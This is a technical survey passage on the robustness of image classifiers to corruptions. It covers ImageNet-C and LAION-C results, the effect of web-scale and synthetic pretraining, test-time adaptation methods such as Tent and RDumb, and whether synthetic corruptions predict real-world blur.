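Most of the networks compared so far were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Many current networks are first trained on a far larger collection, which can make the same design much more robust, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues found with ViT-L/16. But the largest collections come from the web with little filtering, and some of their images are noisy, blurred or heavily compressed. Part of the gain could therefore come from training on the kinds of corruption that ImageNet-C contains.

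### What more data buys

Wang and colleagues compared networks pretrained on three main collections. ImageNet-21k has about 14 million labelled pictures, WIT-400M has the 400 million captioned web pictures used to train OpenAI's CLIP, and LAION-2B has about two billion captioned web pictures. Some networks also trained on ImageNet-12k, a labelled subset of ImageNet-21k. All the pretrained networks then trained further on ordinary ImageNet. The table shows some of the larger ones, and its first row shows a network trained only on ImageNet.

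| Network | Pretraining data | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2-L | none | 85.1% | 41.9 | 37.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 86.3% | 47.1 | 42.8 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet-21k | 85.8% | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| BEiTv2-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.4% | 28.6 | 25.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 86.3% | 48.3 | 43.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT-400M | 87.6% | 38.7 | 35.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT-400M, ImageNet-12k | 88.0% | 35.2 | 33.7 |
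| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B, ImageNet-12k | 88.0% | 35.8 | 33.5 |

The number of pretraining images does not predict mCE. LAION-2B is five times as large as WIT-400M, yet ViT-L/14 has an mCE almost 10 points worse when pretrained on LAION-2B. For the smaller ViT-B/16, mCE is nearly the same with either collection (50.3 and 50.7). Adding ImageNet-12k, which is far smaller than either web collection, lowered mCE by 3.5 to 8.3 points in all five cases that Wang and colleagues tested.

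BEiTv2-L has the lowest mCE in the comparison, although it was not trained directly on web-scale data. It first learned to fill in hidden patches of ordinary ImageNet images, then trained on labelled ImageNet-21k images. But the targets for those patches came from a component trained to imitate CLIP, so BEiTv2 probably learned some of what CLIP had learned from the web.

Wang and colleagues conclude that distillation can improve robustness as much as fine-tuning a network pretrained on a large dataset. Their evidence comes from BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. A BiT-50 trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger BiT-152 has an mCE of 52.8, compared with 70.6 for a BiT-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned, and 58.9 for a fine-tuned BiT-152 with 937 million parameters.

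The fine-tuned BiT networks are less accurate even on clean images, though. BiT-50 reaches 73.6% and BiT-152 reaches 78.3%, against 82.8% for the distilled BiT-50. Under corruption, the distilled BiT-50 keeps 71% of its clean accuracy and the fine-tuned BiT-152 keeps 69%, so most of the difference between them comes from clean accuracy. Fine-tuned Swin, ViT-L and BEiTv2 networks also have lower mCEs than the distilled network. Distillation is an efficient way to get a robust small network, but this comparison does not show that it can replace pretraining.

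### The best scores on ImageNet-C

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists 12 downloadable ImageNet models in order of their accuracy on ImageNet-C. The top entry, a DeiT-B transformer from April 2022, gets 67.55%, while the best ResNet-50 gets 53.28% and AlexNet gets 21.12%. The list has fallen behind because teams have to submit their own models and none of the 12 learned from web-scale data. In the survey, BEiTv2-L gets 77.8% on ImageNet-C, ten points more than the top entry.

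Reports on new general-purpose networks give a better idea of how robust current models are. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a Meta network with 7 billion parameters, trained on images without labels or captions. To compare it with its competitors, the team froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on top, using ordinary ImageNet pictures. Lower scores on ImageNet-C are better.

| Backbone | Learned from | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
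|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PE | images and text | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | images | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | images | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | images and text | 87.9% | 33.0 |

DINOv3's 19.6 appears to be the best published result. It beats BEiTv2-L under either usual formula, as BEiTv2-L's mCE is 28.6 and its average corruption error is 22.2%. The comparison is rough because the DINOv3 networks ran on images 448 or 512 pixels wide, while the released ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels wide.

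Neither model size nor accuracy on clean images explains the ranking. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters but the worst score of the six models. Web-DINO and DINOv3 have the same number of parameters and were both trained without captions, but Web-DINO's score is 11.6 points higher. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 on clean images but clearly worse on corrupted ones.

### Is ImageNet-C still unfamiliar?

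Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that scores like these no longer measure what they used to. A network trained on clean ImageNet photographs has to generalise to cope with heavy noise, but one trained on LAION has probably seen it already, so a good score may only mean that the test resembles the training data. Wang and colleagues raise the same worry about the CLIP models in their survey.

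Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures for all four families. This shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are. A collection of billions of images will contain a few examples of almost anything. A search for "glitch art" or "photo mosaic" would probably also succeed, although Li and colleagues use both in their own benchmark as unfamiliar effects. But rare examples may be enough. Mintun and colleagues found that a network could handle impulse noise when only a tiny share of the alterations applied to its training images contained it.

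They also argue that if models trained on a collection solve one test almost perfectly and struggle with another, the harder test is probably further from that collection. Models plateau on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differ widely on the new benchmark, LAION-C. Among nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common benchmarks.

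The difficulty of a distortion is a weak guide to whether it is new to a model. A picture can be hard to classify because little of the object is left, even if the distortion is familiar. Li and colleagues also set the difficulty themselves, choosing the distortion strengths so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance at the highest level. Easy distortions may also be new to a model. Li and colleagues included one of their own distortions, a checkerboard of light and dark cells, because it should be rare on the web, yet OpenAI's ViT-L classifies 98.6% of those pictures correctly.

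Their remaining evidence is a distance between collections, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns every picture into a list of numbers, here a ViT-B trained in the manner of CLIP. For each collection, one then computes the average list μ and a matrix Σ that records how the numbers vary together. The distance between collections A and B is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B)^{1/2}\big).$$

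The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore less like the typical LAION picture than ImageNet-C is, but the exposure argument is about atypical pictures. If one LAION picture in a thousand were heavily blurred, the training set would contain millions of blurred examples, but μ and Σ would barely change. Mintun and colleagues rejected average distances for this reason. The two figures would also be easier to interpret alongside the distance between LAION and clean ImageNet, since some of the 40 must come from differences in subject matter.

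The web-pretrained networks in the survey do relatively well on C-bar, even though some of its corruptions, such as concentric sine waves, must be rare online. Eight of the ten have a lower mCE on C-bar than on ImageNet-C, compared with 10 of the 24 networks trained only on ImageNet. If web pretraining helped mainly through exposure to ordinary noise and blur, the web-pretrained networks should do relatively worse on C-bar. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity explains most of the gains, but it is not decisive, because all ten are plain vision transformers, which may suit C-bar for other reasons.

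### Six stranger distortions

LAION-C applies six artificial distortions at five strengths each:

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts random regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares, stars and the like.
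- **Stickers** scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** alternately brightens and darkens the cells of a 14×14 grid.

Two of these mainly hide the object. The shapes cover 62% of it and the stickers 66% at the lowest strength, and both cover more than 90% at the highest.

Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and fruit, so that people could take the same test as the models. They removed validation pictures that showed objects from more than one class and kept 273 per class. They then made 30 distorted versions of each picture, about 131,000 images in total, and tested 58 vision models on them.

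Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in total in a laboratory experiment. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had two more seconds to choose a class, and earned a small bonus for blocks of trials in which they did well. This is a fairer test of human ability than that of Geirhos and colleagues, who allowed 200 milliseconds. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so each human score comes from about six people.

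The next table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Chance is 6.25%. EVA-G and EVA02-L are the two best models, and the "best person" is the best observer for each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
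| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 23.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 19.9% |

The best models match or beat the best people overall, which reverses the 2018 result. The models' lead comes entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that hide the object. On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, which break up texture and outline, the best people average 64% and EVA02-L averages 63%. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only about six people.

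Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' lead on hidden objects. Models may recognise a class from small bits of background that people ignore. Many recent models, including both EVA networks, were also trained to predict the hidden parts of images. In that case, covered objects are not really new to them, and the objection to ImageNet-C also applies to part of LAION-C. This explanation is incomplete, because a version of BEiTv2-L trained the same way got 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

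The EVA networks learned from merged collections of about 30 and 38 million images. A ViT-H pretrained on LAION-2B, a much larger web dataset, averaged 57.3%.

Across 40 models that reached at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about five out of six pairs of models rank in the same order on both. ImageNet-C is therefore still a fair guide to which of two models performs better on unusual images, but a poor guide to how well either one performs.

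Models and people still made different mistakes, and no model's error consistency with people exceeded about 0.45. Differences in accuracy explain some of the gap. An average person gets 53.1% of the checkerboard pictures right and EVA-G gets 97.2%, so their error consistency cannot exceed 0.06 even if the person also makes every mistake that EVA-G makes. How well two people would agree on LAION-C is unknown because each picture had only one human answer. The accuracy table gives stronger evidence that the models work differently, since they succeed on pictures that people cannot make out.

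### The distortions can be learned

Li and colleagues checked that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify, since a test that nobody can pass would be little use for evaluating models. They trained the LAION-trained ViT-H further on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the six LAION-C distortions applied. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. On clean pictures it fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

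It is uncertain whether training raised accuracy on Stickers by 43 points or 16. The smaller figure comes from the accuracies at each strength in the paper's appendix, which average 45.4% before training and 61.0% after. The appendix also shows that the network gets only 14.3% right at the highest strength of Stickers even after training, so that level is probably close to impossible. At the highest strength of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%.

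Li and colleagues use this experiment only to show that the task is solvable, and they advise against training on LAION-C for any other purpose. It is also their best evidence for the exposure argument, because a network already trained on two billion pictures improved enormously after training on the exact distortions. This shows that exposure can produce high scores in such a network, but not that it produced the high scores on ImageNet-C. A direct test would be to train the same network on web data with and without the degraded pictures.

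### Training on pictures that are too clean

Training on generated pictures approximates that test, because image generators rarely produce sensor noise or compression damage. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained only on generated pictures with similar ones trained on real pictures. They tested both kinds on ten corruptions, five from ImageNet-C and five from the depth-aware ImageNet-3DCC. The last column is accuracy on corrupted pictures as a share of clean accuracy.

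| Network | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 34% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 70% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 50% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 67% |
| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 43% |

Networks trained on generated pictures lose far more accuracy under corruption than those trained on real ones. They are also less accurate on clean pictures, so it is better to compare two models with the same clean accuracy. The paper includes two such CLIP models, one trained on 64 million real pictures and the other on 371 million generated ones, both with a clean accuracy of 55%. Under the ordinary, two-dimensional corruptions, the first keeps 44% of that accuracy and the second 31%. A model trained on 371 million pictures, a random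 mixture of real and generated, keeps 52%, the same as a model trained on 371 million real ones. We would expect this if a moderate number of degraded examples were enough to make a model robust.

The wording of the prompts given to the image generator matters too. Singh and colleagues tested ViT-B networks trained on 16 million pictures generated from three kinds of text. The network kept 42% of its accuracy under corruption with bare class names, 44% with full captions, and 54% with the 80 templates that OpenAI wrote for CLIP, although captions gave higher clean accuracy than the templates. They credit the greater variety of the pictures made with the templates. But the templates request blurry, pixelated and JPEG-corrupted photos as well as sketches and sculptures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of requesting corruptions.

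Singh and colleagues attribute their main result to exposure, but they did not measure how much noise or blur the generated pictures or the photographs contain. Generated pictures also differ from photographs in other ways. They carry faint regular traces in their fine detail, and a network that relied on these would fail once noise covered them. The losses also depend on the type of corruption. SynCLR, trained on 600 million generated pictures, averages 40% on the five ImageNet-C corruptions, ten points less than MoCo v3, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. On the five depth-aware corruptions, mostly kinds of blur, SynCLR is slightly ahead, at 59% against 58%.

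### Familiar damage still costs accuracy

If exposure to a corruption made a model immune to it, JPEG compression should have little effect on web-trained models, because it is so common online. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six industrial models (four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2) under nine changes typical of image editing, all of which have counterparts in ImageNet-C.

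They mostly measured stability instead of accuracy. Each model turns a picture x into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, which other programs then use for classification or other tasks. Let f(P(x, k)) be the embedding after an edit P of strength k. Their measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the edited versions and the original:

$$R=\min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \|f(P(x,k))-c\|.$$

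A radius of 0 means the edits don't change the embedding, and 1 is the worst possible value. If an image has only two versions and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is 0.2 and the radius is 0.1. For JPEG compression of ImageNet pictures, the average radius was 0.084 for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINOv2 network of the same design. For defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller radius, 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2.

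Liu and colleagues also measured how much the edits reduced accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over edit strengths. CLIP ViT-L/14 matched images to class names without training on ImageNet labels, while the larger DINOv2 network used a linear classifier trained on those labels.

| Edit | CLIP ViT-L/14 (68.4% clean) | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 (86.6% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass blur | −9.4 points | −3.7 points |
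| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 |

They describe the models as generally non-robust, which seems too strong for these numbers. Averaged over all nine edits, CLIP loses 4.5 points and DINOv2 loses 1.9. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses about 37 points on ImageNet-C, though the corruptions there are stronger and the figures are not directly comparable. Losses were larger on Food101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes, reaching 12.7 points for CLIP under frost. Neither model is immune, since both lose a few points even under JPEG compression. Some loss is unavoidable because compression and blur remove detail that training cannot restore.

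The radius is useful for predicting which pictures a given model will get wrong, since accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. It is less useful for choosing a model, because an embedding can move far without crossing the boundary between two classes. By this measure the larger CLIP networks are less stable than the smaller ones, yet in the survey the larger of two CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet has a much better mCE, 38.7 against 50.7.

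Liu and colleagues also reduced the instability by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. One part of the training objective moved the embedding of each JPEG-compressed copy closer to that of its original, and the other kept the embeddings of clean pictures where they had been. The radius for JPEG compression shrank and clean accuracy hardly changed. Since the model was fine-tuned on the same kind of corruption it was tested on, the gain may not carry over to others.

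## Can a deployed model adapt to a corruption it meets?

Training on a corruption in advance works only if developers can predict it. A camera in use often produces the same kind of damage for hours, which gives software time to adjust the model. This is called test-time adaptation, and it uses only the unlabelled images the model meets in use. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argued that ImageNet-C understates the robustness available when a corruption persists, because it scores every image as if it were the first one with that corruption. An X-ray machine may degrade thousands of images in the same way, and a car may drive through one sandstorm for many frames. They proposed also scoring models after adaptation to 8 images with the same corruption and severity, and after adaptation to all 50,000.

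### Stored averages that no longer fit

Their method relies on batch normalisation, a type of layer in ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks. Each filter in a network produces one channel, a grid of values showing how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. For each value x in a channel, the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch, the group of images that the network processes together. The finished network uses averages stored during training instead, so its answer for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

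A corruption changes the channel's values but not the stored averages. Suppose a channel that responds to edges has a stored mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, with γ = 1 and β = 0. A strong edge with a value of 8 becomes (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If a loss of contrast divides all the channel's values by four, the same edge has a value of 2, which becomes (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A ResNet usually sets negative values to zero in the next step, so the edge disappears. Using the corrupted images' own mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5 restores the edge to (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2.

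A few images give only a rough estimate of the new mean and variance, so Schneider and colleagues blend it with the stored values:

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2.$$

Here s is the stored values, t is the values from n test images, and N is the number of images the stored values count for. When N and n are both 8, the edge in the example becomes −0.34, so the blend recovers only part of the signal.

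The table gives mCE for ResNet-50s. The last column uses 50,000 images for the standard network and 4,096 for the others.

| Training | No adaptation | 8 images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Re-estimating the averages improves the standard network almost as much as retraining it with DeepAugment, and it needs no labels or retraining. The gains also add to those from augmentation. AugMix leads standard training by 11.4 points before adaptation and 11.2 after, so adaptation and augmentation seem to repair different kinds of damage.

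Without blending, the standard network needed about 8 images to beat its unadapted score and got most of the gain with 16 to 32. With blending at N = 16, even a single image lowered mCE to 71.4. Re-estimating the statistics cannot help on clean ImageNet images, and it lowers accuracy when batches are small.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features the network relies on often survive the corruption and only need rescaling. That fits their results on ImageNet-C, but the method did nothing for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies almost every time. It also didn't help models pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One ResNeXt-101 stayed at about 51.6, and a larger one worsened from 45.7 to 47.3.

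### Learning from the model's own confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjusted the scales γ and shifts β, which make up less than 1% of a network's parameters. With no labels to learn from, they minimised the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where p_c is the probability given to class c. Entropy is low when the network is confident. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction 0.33. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, which is the reason for using confidence as a substitute for labels.

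For each batch of 64 ImageNet-C images, Tent re-estimates the means and variances, makes its predictions, and then adjusts every γ and β by one small step to lower the entropy of those predictions. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch. Average error on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the means and variances alone and about 61% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Tent can also make errors more frequent when the starting model is poor. A network trained on handwritten digits got 71.3% of photographed house numbers wrong, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. If most predictions are wrong, making the network more confident probably reinforces the mistakes.

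### Long runs and resets

A network that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty has zero entropy on every prediction. Short tests rarely reach that point, because researchers normally restart the model for each corruption and severity. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested what happens without restarts. They define collapse as accuracy below that of the same model without adaptation.

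Press and colleagues' benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image. It gradually weakens one while strengthening the other, as when fog turns into rain, and then moves on to the next pair. Severity changes in steps of 0.25. To keep the difficulty constant, they first measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on every combination, using 463 million corrupted images. They then chose paths through these combinations along which the model's accuracy stayed near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual long test, which runs through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 one after another.

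The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with several adaptation methods. ETA is a version of Tent that skips images whose predictions are uncertain or similar to earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the network and restores a few random weights at every step.

| Method | 15 corruptions in a row | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
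|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated averages only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. This raises ETA's accuracy on the medium runs from 1.1% to 38.9%. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy after about 12,500 images. The exact interval also matters little. On the four validation corruptions, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 batches, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. Re-estimating the averages never collapsed, because it starts afresh with each batch and errors cannot build up.

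RDumb does not always beat EATA. Press and colleagues compared the two on nine networks, and RDumb was ahead on seven in the medium runs but on only five in the hard ones. On a small Swin transformer in the hard runs, RDumb's accuracy was 8.0%, below the 9.3% of the unadapted network, so it collapsed by their definition. But on a ViT-B in the medium runs, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

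Many newer methods try to prevent collapse with a teacher, a second copy of the network whose predictions serve as labels for the copy being adapted, the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and each step typically combines 99.9% of the old average with 0.1% of the student's new weights. The original weights make up 37% of the average after 1,000 steps and almost nothing after 10,000, so the student's mistakes end up in its own labels. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that a teacher updated this way only delays collapse. A simple method of this kind reached 27.3% accuracy on one pass through the 15 corruptions, but averaged 7.9% over twenty passes and 1.6% on CCC. With a teacher that never changed, it reached 28.8%, 31.3% and 27.2% on the same three tests.

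That result is less impressive than it looks, because Press and colleagues got 31.5% on one pass and 27.9% on medium CCC just by re-estimating the averages, which the fixed-teacher method also does. The fixed teacher may have prevented harm without adding much. Sójka and colleagues did better with a different training objective, which makes the representations of two altered copies of an image more alike. With a fixed teacher, it reached 31.8% on CCC.

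### Single images, mixed corruptions and ordered classes

Most of these tests supply 64 images at a time, all with similar damage and from a random mixture of classes. Images from real cameras often meet none of these conditions. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on ImageNet-C at severity 5. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 18.0% of images right without adaptation. Tent lowered this to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, when images arrived one at a time, and to 2.1% when they arrived class by class.

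Batch normalisation explains much of why adaptation can fail. A model can adapt by re-estimating the layer's averages from the images it meets, but one image gives a poor estimate for a whole corruption. If a batch contains only zebras, the channel that responds to stripes has a high mean, and subtracting that mean removes the evidence for "zebra". Mixed corruptions need different averages, but the layer has only one set. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, re-estimating the averages lowered a ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

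Other networks avoid the problem by normalising each image separately, so they have no stored averages to correct. Group normalisation does this over groups of channels, and layer normalisation, which most transformers use, does it over all the features of an image or patch. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4, better than the ordinary network's 76.7 but worse than its 62.2 after adaptation. Tent can still adjust the scales and shifts in these networks, with mixed results. The next table gives accuracy at severity 5.

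| Network and method | One image at a time | Class by class | 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation, unadapted | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tent | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| SAR² | 53.8% | 51.7% | 43.3% |
| ViT-B, unadapted | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| SAR² | 67.4% | 64.6% | 61.2% |

Tent's average for ViT-B hides failures on some corruptions. When adapting on one image at a time, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 9.5% to 42.2% but lowered it under shot noise from 6.7% to 1.0%. Niu and colleagues found that a collapse tends to come just after a few images with very large gradients (proposed changes to the parameters). Their method, SAR², skips images with high entropy and looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the entropy. It also keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class.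 The mean of these averages should not resemble any one class, so SAR² penalises the network for classifying it confidently.

SAR² took 226 seconds to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor, about twice as long as Tent. A method that adapts to 64 altered copies of each image and then resets took 15.5 hours and reached only 39.1% accuracy with ViT-B. Some of the gain with SAR² may come from a weak starting point, since the ViT-B that Press and colleagues used classified 40.1% of the severity-5 images correctly without adaptation.

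### Transformers and CLIP

More recent work checks whether a classifier's predictions collapse onto a few classes. *CAMA* (2026) tested classifiers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. On clean images, the most frequently predicted class received 10% of predictions. Under the strongest corruptions, this share rose to 25% for ConvNeXt-Base and 16% for ViT-B. Tent raised ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy from 69.1% to 81.9%, but the share was still 20%. A method designed to counter the imbalance reduced the share to 11% and raised accuracy to 89.0%. Because the test images are balanced across classes, we can conclude little from this result about a camera that mostly sees one kind of object.

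CLIP has been harder to adapt. Because it matches images to class names, methods can change the image side, the text side or neither. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods in its main experiment, all run in one codebase. Without adaptation, CLIP's ViT-B/16 classified 66.7% of clean ImageNet images and 25.5% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Seven of the methods scored below the unadapted model on ImageNet-C. The best, DeYO, reached 35.0%. It is an older method, designed for ordinary classifiers, that adjusts normalisation layers and uses shape information to choose which images to learn from. Adjusting those layers brought almost no gain on unusual photographs and drawings. This would make sense if noise and blur mainly disturb the scale of a network's internal signals, while a drawing changes what the signals mean.

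Changing CLIP's text prompts does little to improve its accuracy on corrupted images. Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the words around the class name separately for each image, left accuracy on ImageNet-C at 25.6%. When Huang and colleagues let the adjustments accumulate across images without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Naming the corruption in the prompt does not help much either. *Uniformity First* (2025) tested whether CLIP could match images to prompts such as "a photo corrupted by fog", and CLIP recognised few of the 15 corruption types. Even for those it did recognise, such as fog, adding the name to the prompt barely improved object recognition or made it worse.

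Tent also works poorly with CLIP because it relies on confidence. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that CLIP with Tent reaches 25.2% accuracy at severity 5 and is highly confident even in its wrong answers. *Mint* (2025) instead adjusts CLIP to spread apart the embeddings of the predicted classes, which corruption pushes together. It keeps running totals so that it can work with small batches.

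*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods on clean images, unusual photographs and drawings, but not on synthetic corruptions. Newer methods that adapt to one image at a time improved little on early prompt tuning, and gains in accuracy often came with losses in trustworthiness, measured partly by calibration.

*ClipTTT* (2026) adapts a model that answers in text by updating it on the corrupted image it is given, with CLIP as a guide. CLIP's score for the match between image and description improved for all 15 corruption types. That is partly expected because CLIP also guides the updates, but the descriptions also mentioned fewer objects that were not in the image.

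## Do synthetic corruptions predict failures on real degraded images?

Nearly all the results so far come from clean photographs with corruptions added by software. This makes experiments cheap and easy to control, but users care about photographs taken through real fog or with a shaking hand. In 2020, two research teams reached opposite conclusions about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real pictures.

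### Two teams, two answers

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions used existing pictures altered by a program, while the natural ones used unaltered pictures from a different source. One natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. Models are less accurate on it than on the original.

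A model's accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2, so Taori and colleagues scored models by effective robustness, which counts only accuracy beyond that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the ordinary and shifted test sets, and β is the curve fitted to standard models. Suppose standard models that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on ImageNetV2. A model that scores 76% and 66% then has an effective robustness of 2 points.

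Among models with special training or extra data, this score on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the same score on ImageNetV2. Extra training data was the only method that helped on several natural tests, and its gains were small. The best such model lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes, called Real Blurry Images. They compared each network's error on these photographs with its average error on the four ImageNet-C blurs. The last column below is the reduction in error on real blur divided by the reduction on synthetic blur.

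| Network | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 65% | 58.7% | – |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 59% | 54.8% | 65% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% | 63% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 45% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 39% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 35% |

Every method that reduced error on synthetic blur also reduced it on real blur, and adversarial training made both worse. The ten networks compared rank in nearly the same order on both tests. But the gains were much smaller on real photographs, and a smaller share of the gain carried over for augmentation methods than for a deeper network or more training data. These shares are rough, because the synthetic error rates are rounded and each error rate on 1,000 photographs is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

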